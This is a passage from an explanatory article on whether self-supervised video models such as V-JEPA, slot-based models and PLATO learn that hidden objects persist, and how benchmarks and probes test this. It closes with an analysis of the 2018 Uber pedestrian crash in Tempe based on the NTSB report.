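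The blocks have another weakness as preparation for driving. Each block stays in the same place for the whole clip, so the model often has frames of the ball from both before and after it crosses the hidden area, and can fill in the path between them. A car approaching a parked van has only the frames from before the child disappeared. Hiding the future frames would match the car's situation better. However, Garrido and colleagues tried blocks, blocks combined with hidden future frames, and randomly hidden patches, and all three produced models that did better than chance on their test. The exact design of the mask may therefore matter less than this reasoning suggests, at least for the short videos in that test.

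Clip length sets a firmer limit, because if an object stays hidden for longer than the clip lasts, no training example links its disappearance with its return. V-JEPA's clips lasted about three seconds. V-JEPA 2's lasted up to 16 seconds, but only in the last 12,000 of its 252,000 training steps. Assran and colleagues also tried clips two and four times as long and saw no further improvement on their tests. But those tests mostly measure whether a model can identify the action or object in a clip, which usually doesn't require memory lasting half a minute.

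### Splitting a scene into objects

V-JEPA produces a representation for each patch, so a car may be spread over dozens of them, and nothing in the design groups them together. Other models have a separate place to represent each object, called a *slot*. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used way to fill the slots without labels.

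The method starts with a list of features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that describe different places in a picture, and a smaller number of slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ filled with random numbers. The slots then compete for the features. For each feature $i$ and slot $j$, the program calculates a matching score $M_{i,j}$ and turns the scores into shares:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

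The functions $k$ and $q$ are learned, and convert features and slots into lists of the same length $D$ so that the program can compare them. The shares for each feature add up to 1. If a feature scores 2, 1 and 0 with three slots, they get 67, 24 and 9 percent of it, so a slot can gain a larger share only if the others lose some. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features it has won and updates itself:

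$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{i,j}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{i,j}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

Here $v$ is another learned conversion, and GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the old slot to replace. After three rounds, a slot that started slightly closer to the features of a red cube usually represents the whole cube.

The training signal comes from the picture itself. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask showing where it belongs. The program then combines the partial images and compares the result with the original. On pictures of up to six simple computer-generated shapes, the slots' grouping matched the actual objects almost perfectly, scoring 98.8 out of 100. When Locatello and colleagues replaced slot attention with an ordinary network, the score fell to 60.4.

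Objects are harder to separate in real scenes. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing slot methods for relying too much on low-level features and capturing little about what things are. Such a method might well put a pedestrian's bright jacket and dark trousers in different slots. One remedy is to train the slots to reconstruct another self-supervised network's features instead of pixels. A system called DINOSAUR did this and found objects in real photographs, as *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the field.

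Slot attention on a single picture does not train a model to remember anything, because the slots can reconstruct the picture perfectly without representing a ball hidden behind a screen. Video versions usually start each frame with the slots from the previous frame, so that a slot can follow the same object over time. But if the slots have to reconstruct what is visible in every new frame, the slot that represented the ball can switch to something else as soon as the ball disappears.

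### Keeping a hidden object in its slot

Becker, Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Object Permanence from Videos*, designed a model called Loci-Looped to solve this problem. Each slot holds two codes, one for what the object looks like and one for where it is. At every step, the model predicts both codes for the next frame. It also works out new codes from the frame that actually arrives, and then mixes the two. For the appearance code $G$ of a given slot, the rule is

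$$G_t = \alpha\,\tilde{G}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{G}_t$$

where $\tilde{G}_t$ comes from the new frame and $\hat{G}_t$ is the prediction. A similar rule with its own $\alpha$ covers position. When $\alpha$ is 1, the slot relies entirely on the camera. When it is 0, the slot ignores the camera and carries its own prediction forward, so a ball that was rolling to the right keeps rolling behind the screen.

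Loci-Looped learns when to stop relying on the camera without being told. A small network sets $\alpha$ for each slot, partly from an estimate of how much of the object is out of view, and learns to do so by reducing the model's overall prediction error. Training also penalises the model for using camera information, which encourages it to rely on its predictions when they are good enough. If the model loses track of the ball while it is hidden, it will make a large error when the ball reappears. Pixel prediction rewards remembering hidden objects in the same way, but Loci-Looped has a component that can remember them.

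Becker and colleagues trained it on 1,000 computer-generated videos in which up to seven solid objects crossed the scene at constant speed. They tested it on 35 videos in which objects passed behind a large screen and were out of sight for about a quarter of their time in the scene. Of the slots that had picked up an object before it went behind the screen, 96.6 percent were still following it closely when it left the scene. Without the loop that carries predictions forward, the figure was 7.4 percent. For SAVi, an earlier video version of slot attention, it was 3.2 percent.

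They also gave the model a violation-of-expectation test. In 11 videos, two objects went behind the screen and only one came out. The model's prediction error was higher when the missing object should have reappeared, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, on what appears to be a one-sided test). The difference was much clearer when the screen later fell over and there was nothing behind it (p < 0.001). Until then, the model had tended to predict that the missing object was still behind the screen, though no object in its training videos had stayed hidden for good. The analysis left out slots that had failed to track their objects, so the result applies only when tracking worked and doesn't show how often the error would rise overall.

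*Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020) had already described a model that kept an object's predicted state whenever the object disappeared from view. However, that system found objects with a ready-made detector, which had learned from labelled pictures. Loci-Looped finds objects without one, although the researchers had to supply an image of the empty background.

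Loci-Looped's designers also built in one slot per object, separate codes for appearance and position, and a way to estimate how much of each object is out of view. In the debate about infants, that puts the model closer to Spelke's view than a blank network would be, because it starts with something like the idea of a bounded object and learns when to treat one as still there. The objects it trained on never changed speed or direction, so it has had no training on anything like a hidden pedestrian who stops, turns round or bends down.

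### Hiding whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) combines slots with V-JEPA's way of learning from hidden parts by hiding entire objects from the predictor. An encoder that was trained beforehand and stays fixed divides each frame into slots. The program then picks some of the objects and removes their slots from all of the recent history except the first moment, which is kept to identify the missing objects. The predictor has to reconstruct what happened to those objects and predict the future of every object.

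This prevents the model from using the easiest shortcuts, such as filling in a billiard ball from its visible half or from its position one frame earlier. The model has to use the other balls, for example by inferring a collision when one of them suddenly changes course. Hiding four of the seven slots during training raised the model's accuracy on "what would have happened if" questions about colliding objects from 47.7 to 68.8 percent.

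This method rewards inference about unseen objects more directly than the others described here, but it has problems with real occlusion. The fixed encoder supplies the answers the model is trained to match. If that encoder loses an object when it goes behind a screen, as SAVi usually did in Becker's test, the answer for the hidden object is wrong and the model will learn to reproduce the mistake. An object that moves alone is also a poor training example, because the other objects give no evidence of where it went. In use, the model also takes as input a complete history in which nothing is hidden.

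Wen and colleagues published Slot-JEPA in October 2026. It builds on V-JEPA 2.1 and separates what is in the scene from where it is. A set of slots stays fixed throughout a scene, and each one has a mask that shows where its content appears in every frame. Multiplying the slots by their masks and adding up the results approximately recovers the original patch representations:

$$z_{t,n} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k,n}\, s_k$$

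Here $z_{t,n}$ is the representation of patch $n$ at time $t$, and $m_{t,k,n}$ is the share of slot $k$ in it. Since the slots do not change, the model only has to predict how the masks move. The score for each prediction depends partly on how far the predicted mask would have to move to match the real one, so a slightly misplaced mask is penalised less than one on the wrong side of the picture.

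A fixed slot preserves what a hidden object looked like. However, its mask covers only places where the object's content appears, so when the object is fully hidden, nothing may be left to show where it is. The scoring method applies only a limited penalty when a mask shrinks or vanishes. That is sensible for describing pictures, but it means nothing built into Slot-JEPA pushes it to keep track of where a hidden object has gone. A slot may also cover several objects, part of an object or the background, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If one slot covered both a child and the van beside her, its mask would hardly change when she walked behind the van.

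### Signals other than pictures

The order of frames in a video can help a model learn to find objects without labels. In *Unsupervised Intuitive Physics from Visual Observations*, Ehrhardt, Monszpart and colleagues (2018) trained a network to pick out one point in each frame of a video of a rolling ball, while a second network tried to tell from those points whether the frames were in their original order. Shuffling the frames breaks up the smooth path of a point on the ball but makes no difference to a fixed point on the table, so the first network learned to find the ball without anyone marking it. Other networks then learned from the ball's tracks to predict where it would roll. The balls usually stayed visible to the overhead camera, so the networks learned about motion but little about how objects continue to exist when hidden.

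Distance is another useful signal. SAVi learned by predicting how each part of the picture moved, and its successor SAVi++ by predicting depth, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). A car with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, records depth automatically. Depth makes it easier to distinguish a pedestrian from a wall of the same colour behind her and to tell which of two objects is in front. Like a camera, lidar cannot detect objects hidden behind a van.

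Touch can provide information that neither of them does. When a robot reaches behind a box and its hand closes on a mug, the pressure is direct evidence that the mug is still there. If the robot records video and pressure together, a model can learn to predict one from the other, and a model that doesn't keep track of the hidden mug will predict the wrong pressure. This would give robots something like the experience that helps infants notice when one ball has turned into another. Touch is of little use to cars, since they should usually avoid contact.

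Machines can also record their own movements without extra work. Assran and colleagues trained a second predictor for V-JEPA 2 on less than 62 hours of robot video. They worked out what the robot had done between frames from the logged position of its hand. *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds rollouts that differ from the originals only in the action, so the model can learn what the action itself changed.

Movement may help a model learn about hidden objects mainly by revealing them. As a car passes a parked van, its cameras get a view of the pavement behind the van and anyone standing there. Later frames therefore show what was hidden in earlier ones, without anyone having to label them. A model could learn a lot from this if its clips are long enough to show the scene both before and after the person comes into view, and if its recordings include enough vans with people behind them.

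## Do these systems expect a hidden object to still exist?

V-JEPA's training doesn't require it to keep track of hidden objects, though it might learn to do so anyway. Researchers have mostly tested this with the violation-of-expectation method from infant studies, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. V-JEPA did very well on an early set of test videos, but it and other models scored little better than guessing on a harder set. A study from October 2026 found that a model can do well on the early videos and still lose track of a hidden moving ball within about 0.3 seconds.

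### How to measure a model's surprise

In the method that Garrido and colleagues used, a program gives V-JEPA the first few frames of a short window of video, and V-JEPA predicts a representation of the rest. The program then encodes the frames that actually followed and adds up the differences:

$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{z}_t$ is the prediction for the window that starts at frame $t$, and $z_t$ is the encoder's representation of what came next. The program moves the window two frames at a time and averages $S_t$ to get the surprise for the whole video.

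To score a model, the program compares the model's surprise on two videos that match except that something impossible happens in one. The model gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Matching the videos matters because most prediction error comes from things other than impossible events, such as a busy scene or a fast ball. In Garrido's tests of object permanence, V-JEPA's average prediction error was about 0.56 for the possible videos, and making the event impossible added only about 0.008, or 1.4 percent. A vehicle has no matched video of the street it is on, so it would need another way to detect such a small difference.

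### PLATO and separate objects

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model learns physics better if it represents a scene as separate objects. The model, PLATO, gives each object in a frame its own code of 16 numbers. A second network uses the codes from all the frames so far to model how the objects affect each other and predict each object's code in the next frame. For comparison, the researchers built "flat" models that used a single code for the whole scene. In one of these, the code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined.

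The models learned from 300,000 short computer-generated videos of simple objects. The test videos were made using a method that Riochet and colleagues pioneered for a test called IntPhys. Suppose one video shows a ball rolling behind a screen and coming out again, and another shows the same scene with no ball. While the screen completely hides the ball, the two videos look identical. Swapping their endings at that moment makes the ball vanish in one new video and appear from nowhere in the other. Together, the two impossible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two possible ones, so a model cannot succeed just because some frames are harder to predict.

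PLATO got more of these sets right than the 128-number flat model on all five concepts:

| What the test checks | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects do not change direction for no reason | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects do not vanish when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Objects do not change features such as shape | 66% | 49% |

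The flat model scored at chance on three of the five concepts, including the persistence of hidden objects. PLATO did better but still got about a third of the persistence tests wrong. It averaged 75 percent across the five concepts after training on only 28 hours of video. Without retraining, it also got 97 and 79 percent right on two versions of Baillargeon's rotating-screen experiment from another group's test set.

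The researchers gave PLATO information that a camera does not provide: the outline of every object in every frame, and tracking that kept each object in the same place in the model over time. They point out that an untrained PLATO with the same information showed no effect, so the model must have learned something about physics from the videos. But the tracking solved part of the problem in advance, because PLATO never had to work out whether the ball that came out from behind a pillar was the one that had gone behind it.

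### V-JEPA's 98 percent

V-JEPA has no object codes and is not given outlines, so its results are more relevant to learning from raw video. Garrido and colleagues tested it on three sets of paired videos without training it on any of them. It got 98 percent of pairs right on IntPhys, 66 percent on a larger computer-generated set called GRASP, and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, which has films of real objects. V-JEPA was the only model that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers asked to name the impossible video.

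A smaller V-JEPA scored 86, 71 and 72 percent on the object permanence tests in the three sets, while untrained networks scored 51 to 54 percent. It was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting that one solid object passed through another, or that an object stayed still after a collision. The researchers suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to handle objects to learn about them.

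Answering these tests correctly may not require much memory. Garrido and colleagues varied the context length, which is the number of frames V-JEPA receives before it has to predict, and short contexts usually worked best. With two frames, V-JEPA gets about a quarter of a second of IntPhys video and predicts nearly two seconds ahead. It can therefore start while a ball is still visible and predict past the moment when the ball should come out from behind a screen. The researchers thought this might be why short contexts helped, and they suspected that V-JEPA would struggle to bring back a red ball that had appeared early in the context and then gone out of sight.

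V-JEPA also did much worse when it had to judge each video by itself, as a vehicle would. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA got fewer than 1 percent of the object-permanence pairs wrong when the event happened behind a screen. But an impossible video got a lower surprise score than a randomly picked possible one 28 percent of the time for events behind a screen, and 8 percent of the time for visible events. For the smaller V-JEPA, the figure behind a screen was 48 percent, which is close to guessing. People made about as many errors as the largest V-JEPA on these videos (30 percent behind a screen), so V-JEPA's errors there may be partly because the videos are hard.

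### A harder test

To make a more demanding test, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used a game engine to produce the 1,416 videos in *IntPhys 2*, which have realistic lighting, textures and backgrounds. In every scene, an object goes out of view, sometimes because the camera turns away and then back. Objects stay hidden longer than in many earlier tests. Three people rated how plausible each video was, and their majority verdict was right for 96 percent of the main set.

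The models did far worse:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |

These scores somewhat overstate the models' abilities, because the researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. V-JEPA did better on object permanence alone, scoring 63 percent with a still camera and 68 percent with a moving one, but those figures come from small groups of videos. The language models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

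Cosmos-Predict1, one of Nvidia's video generators, scored 85 percent on IntPhys. It predicts compressed video that a program can turn back into pixels, and Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel predictor. Its result suggests that models that predict pixels don't always score as low as VideoMAEv2 did.

Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important reason the models failed. That is plausible, since the models work with short windows and the objects stay hidden for longer. However, IntPhys 2 differs from IntPhys in several ways, and the models were close to chance even when the camera did not move. A model that could not follow a ball through realistic shadows would fail even if it could remember hidden objects.

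### Learning from what infants see

Learning from internet video doesn't seem to be the reason these models score poorly on IntPhys 2. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model scored 0.50, which is chance, while a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 0.54. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 0.53, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 0.52.

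Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough for current designs, and suggest adding recordings of the child's actions and movements. Their scores fit that idea but are weak evidence for it. All four models scored near chance, so the test could hardly show whether one kind of video is better than another.

SAYCam also contains only about half as many hours of video as the roughly 950 hours an infant has been awake by three and a half months, and its footage comes from three children. The recordings start at six months, after infants have begun to look longer when a hidden object seems to vanish. A model's failure to learn object permanence from SAYCam therefore does not rule out learning it by watching.

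### Is the error in the right place?

A model can also get a pair right for the wrong reason. If a ball vanishes and the model happens to make larger errors elsewhere in the picture, its average surprise still rises. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked for this by marking where and when the two videos in each pair differ, then measuring surprise only there. They trained V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera video from infants and young children, and tested it on the videos from the PLATO study.

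For one early version of this model, the local and whole-picture measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7 percent. Only the whole-picture measure was right on 19 of these, and only the local measure was right on the other 24. Noise could explain much of the disagreement, because this version got fewer than half the pairs right by either measure. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89 percent of pairs.

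The model that Su and colleagues had trained on SAYCam shows more clearly that a good overall score can hide a lack of sensitivity to the impossible event itself. On tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, its score fell from about 80 percent to 54 percent when Xu and Cai counted only errors in the right place. The original large V-JEPA's score rose from about 68 to 73 percent on the same tests, so this does not always happen.

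### What the model predicts for the hidden place

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, took a more direct approach. They examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the place where a hidden object should be, without waiting for anything to reappear. They call their method a belief probe, but "belief" here means only which of two possible scenes the prediction resembles more. It works like this:

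1. A program draws two videos in which a ball rolls along a straight path for about half a second. After that, the ball keeps rolling in one video and vanishes in the other.
2. The program removes the strip around the ball's path from that moment on. What remains of the two videos is identical.
3. V-JEPA 2's encoder processes what remains, and its predictor fills in representations for the missing strip. The researchers use both exactly as Meta released them.
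4. The encoder also processes each complete video, strip included. Every 0.27 seconds of video, the program checks which of the two complete versions the prediction is closer to.

To measure how much closer it is, they use a relative form of surprise:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

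Here $\hat{z}$ is the prediction for the place where the ball should be, and $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ are the encoder's representations of that place with and without the ball. A positive $e$ counts as "present".

The researchers ran this on 60 scenes with balls of different sizes and different numbers of other moving shapes. As a control, they ran the same scenes without ever drawing a ball, to find out how often the method would report one for no reason. These are the results for the middle-sized of the three versions of V-JEPA 2 that they tested, as the percentage of scenes that counted as "present":

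| Time since the ball was last visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving ball, control | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary ball, control | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |

All three versions lost the moving ball after the first step, and the largest did little better than the others. The middle-sized version did best with a stationary ball, keeping it in an average of 41 percent of scenes from 0.53 seconds on, compared with 16 percent for the smallest version and 13 percent for the largest. A program that copied the last visible view of the stationary ball into the gap would have passed about 97 percent of the time.

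The encoder did have information about the hidden ball. In another set of scenes, a box closes over the ball and moves away. From the encoder's representation of the closed box, a simple classifier could tell with at least 91 percent accuracy whether a ball was inside, for the full 3.5 seconds tested. When the researchers applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's forecast of the opened box, it detected a ball in only 2 percent of scenes after half a second, and in none after longer delays.

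The encoder processes all 32 frames of the clip together, about four seconds of video, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the ball went in. The result therefore doesn't suggest that the encoder remembers the ball as a driver would, or that the information would remain once those frames had dropped out of the clip. The encoder did worse with footage of real hands to which the researchers had added a coin. A classifier detected the coin 75 to 89 percent of the time while the hand was open, but only 56 to 59 percent once the hand had closed.

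### How much depends on the test

V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90 percent of each clip hidden, so the main test, which hides only a narrow strip, differs from its training. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried setups closer to that training. When they hid the same block of the path throughout the clip, all three versions still lost the ball within about half a second. When they also hid 90 percent of the rest of the picture, the middle-sized version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two lost it within about 0.3 seconds.

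The predictor probably fills a gap using whatever surrounds it at that moment, much as it could fill in part of a car door from the surrounding paint. If the surroundings are missing too, the middle-sized version uses what happened earlier. Another experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers showed the ball again at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only at the step next to its reappearance. But the researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis, and say their later training experiments do not support the idea that the masks alone are the cause.

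The main test seems more relevant to vehicles. A car's cameras normally show most of the street, with one part blocked by a van, rather than scattered patches that make up a tenth of the picture.

The ball also leaves a trace in the prediction. On a scale where 0 matches the empty path and 1 matches the path with a ball, the middle-sized version's predictions for a moving ball averaged 0.38 after about a second, compared with 0.12 when there had never been a ball. A classifier trained on the predictor's output could tell these two cases apart almost perfectly. An engineer might be able to use that trace, but a planner that used the prediction as is would treat the path as empty.

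Other kinds of model had similar trouble. VideoMAE, an earlier version of the pixel predictor in Garrido's study, kept track of even the largest ball for only 0.3 seconds. Cosmos-Predict1 did better when the ball was in a box that stayed still. It gave more weight to a ball being in the box than it did when a ball had rolled out of the picture instead, in 97 percent of scenes after about one second and 87 percent after two. When the box moved, these figures fell to 53 and 23 percent. According to Xie and Alanwar, Esmati and colleagues found in 2026 that some video generators hold physical information that does not appear in the videos they produce.

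### What further training changed

Xie and Alanwar gave the predictor a small amount of extra training, 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes in which balls go into boxes. The share of scenes in which it predicted a ball inside a moving box rose from 5 percent or less to 100 percent. The share stayed at zero for boxes that had never held a ball. With backgrounds taken from real video, the model still got 85 to 97 percent right.

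Part of this success was to be expected, since the same program drew the training and test scenes. In a test without boxes, the retrained model also kept predicting a ball after the clip had ended with the ball's path empty. It did this in most scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A car that did the same might keep predicting a pedestrian after its cameras had shown an empty pavement.

Training on real video had more mixed effects. The researchers trained the smallest version for another 16,000 steps with V-JEPA's usual kind of mask, using either internet videos or recordings of people and robots handling things. Its predictions then retained a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one in most scenes. When the researchers added a few computer-drawn box scenes and masks that hide part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip, the model's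 predictions retained a stationary ball throughout the test. But the model then tended to predict that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. A vehicle with the same fault would predict that a pedestrian walking behind a van had stopped where they disappeared from view.

In their most realistic experiment, Xie and Alanwar retrained both the encoder and the predictor on footage of hands with added coins. The model had to tell whether a hand had closed on a coin, had its coin taken before it closed, or had never held one. It was right in all eight test events from one collection, and in most or all of four more involving people it had not trained on. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a model can learn to use what happened before a hand closed.

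These experiments suggest that a model trained to predict representations can still keep track of hidden objects. The new training differed from Meta's in several ways, so the experiments do not show which change was responsible.

### Why the test scores did not follow

Most of this extra training also raised V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys, which would normally count as evidence that it had learned object permanence. To check, Xie and Alanwar gave the middle-sized version three other kinds of training on computer-drawn scenes, without any special practice with boxes. The scenes looked alike but the objects in them behaved differently:

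| Extra training | IntPhys score | Scenes in which it kept a moving ball for 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

The model trained on scenes where nothing moved got almost the highest IntPhys score, but it usually lost track of a moving ball once the ball was hidden. Training on objects that jumped at random produced a model that kept track of the ball more often, though its score was lower. The score may be lower because a model trained on jumps makes a smaller error when an object jumps in a test video. Even so, this training raised the score by 4.5 points over the original model, perhaps because the model adapted to computer-drawn pictures.

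Training on real hands had the opposite effect from training on boxes. It improved the model's expectations about hidden coins but lowered its IntPhys score to between 27 and 31 percent, far below chance. Training on boxes had worked well on the researchers' own scenes, but it did not help on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 scored between 52.8 and 54.0 percent before the training and between 51.2 and 54.2 percent after it.

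The original model scored 84 percent on IntPhys, even though it lost a moving ball almost at once in the main probe. The way IntPhys scores are calculated may explain this. The program hides the whole of each future frame, so the predictor cannot use the surroundings to fill in what is missing and has to rely on earlier frames. That resembles the probe in which the researchers hid 90 percent of the picture, where only the middle-sized version kept the ball. That version was also the only one with a high IntPhys score, at 84 percent against 61 for the smallest and 54 for the largest. This explanation is only a possibility, because Xie and Alanwar do not explain why the versions differ.

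Their conclusions about IntPhys need some caution too. When they combined the surprise values with a rule closer to Garrido and colleagues', the models trained on motionless and randomly jumping objects scored about the same. The original model scored 70 percent under their version of that rule, while published scores for V-JEPA models are between 87 and 98 percent. It is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from IntPhys and how much from how they calculated the scores.

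An experiment with magic tricks gives another reason to doubt that prediction error measures surprise. Xie and Alanwar showed V-JEPA 2 films of tricks that people had rated for surprise. Its prediction error followed the amount of movement in the picture and did not rise further at the moments that had surprised people.

### Which claim survives?

The evidence supports the more modest claim that a model can become sensitive to some impossible events by watching ordinary video without labels. Garrido and colleagues showed this by comparison with untrained networks on three test sets, and no later work has overturned it. The claim holds best for simple scenes and short delays. The finding also gives some support to their view that a machine can acquire such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects, although infants may acquire theirs differently.

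To say that a system keeps a lasting record of hidden objects is a stronger claim, and the released versions of V-JEPA 2 that Xie and Alanwar tested do not seem to keep one. That finding comes from computer-drawn scenes in which objects moved along one straight path at one speed, and the researchers did not repeat the test on real video of objects passing behind things. They also did not test V-JEPA 2.1, or the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot actions, or any model with a built-in memory. Testing a model known to remember hidden objects would have helped show whether the probe can detect such a memory. Loci-Looped might have been suitable, since its slots usually kept following objects behind a screen.

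For avoiding accidents, keeping a record of hidden objects matters more than being sensitive to unexpected events. If a model no longer represents a child who has walked behind a van, its prediction error stays normal while she is out of sight, because the van looks as predicted. The error rises only when she steps out, and the car should have slowed down before then.

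## What happens on the road when a vehicle loses track of someone?

The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and continued to detect her until it hit her, but its software kept discarding the record of where she had been. The crash is an imperfect example of failed object permanence because she was not hidden behind anything, but it shows what a vehicle can get wrong when it doesn't treat someone as the same object from one moment to the next.

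### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, at about ten at night on a dry road with street lighting. The woman was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand kerb, at a place with no crosswalk.

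Uber's software used an object's past positions and its class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") to predict where the object would go. The class supplied a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
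| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
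| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that to work.

The situation then met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster change in braking than a set limit. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't warn the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the car still couldn't avoid the woman within those limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle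 slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### The discarded history

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stand still. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software had a little history to use, but it assumed that anything classed as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never combined the several seconds of data that showed something crossing the road at walking pace.

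When Uber's software changed an object's label, it treated the object as a new one, even though it had barely moved. Infants seem to have the opposite priority, since they expect an object to persist well before they expect it to keep its colour.

The software's treatment of pedestrians was also at fault, because it assigned no goal to those away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classed her as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one at all. The NTSB attributed this to Uber's design, which made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

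A correct prediction would have come in time even quite late. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits, so the situation would not yet have counted as an emergency and the one-second wait would not have applied. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Real brakes take a moment to act, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

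### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her, and does not mention the software's predictions. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and her eyes were off the road from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or slow the car.

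The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its cars. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It treated the software's limitations as a risk that Uber knew to expect but did not manage adequately.

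The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This counts against the idea that the car's main problem was a failure to anticipate, because a simple system that braked late might have saved her.

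A learned expectation that objects persist could have improved the predicted path. A model like V-JEPA has no list of classes to switch between, so it would not have restarted its prediction for that reason. It might still have predicted her movements badly, since few of its training recordings would show someone pushing a bicycle across a fast road at night. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 16,800 northbound vehicles on that stretch in a day. Better prediction alone would also not have fixed the one-second wait, the disconnected Volvo brakes or the phone.

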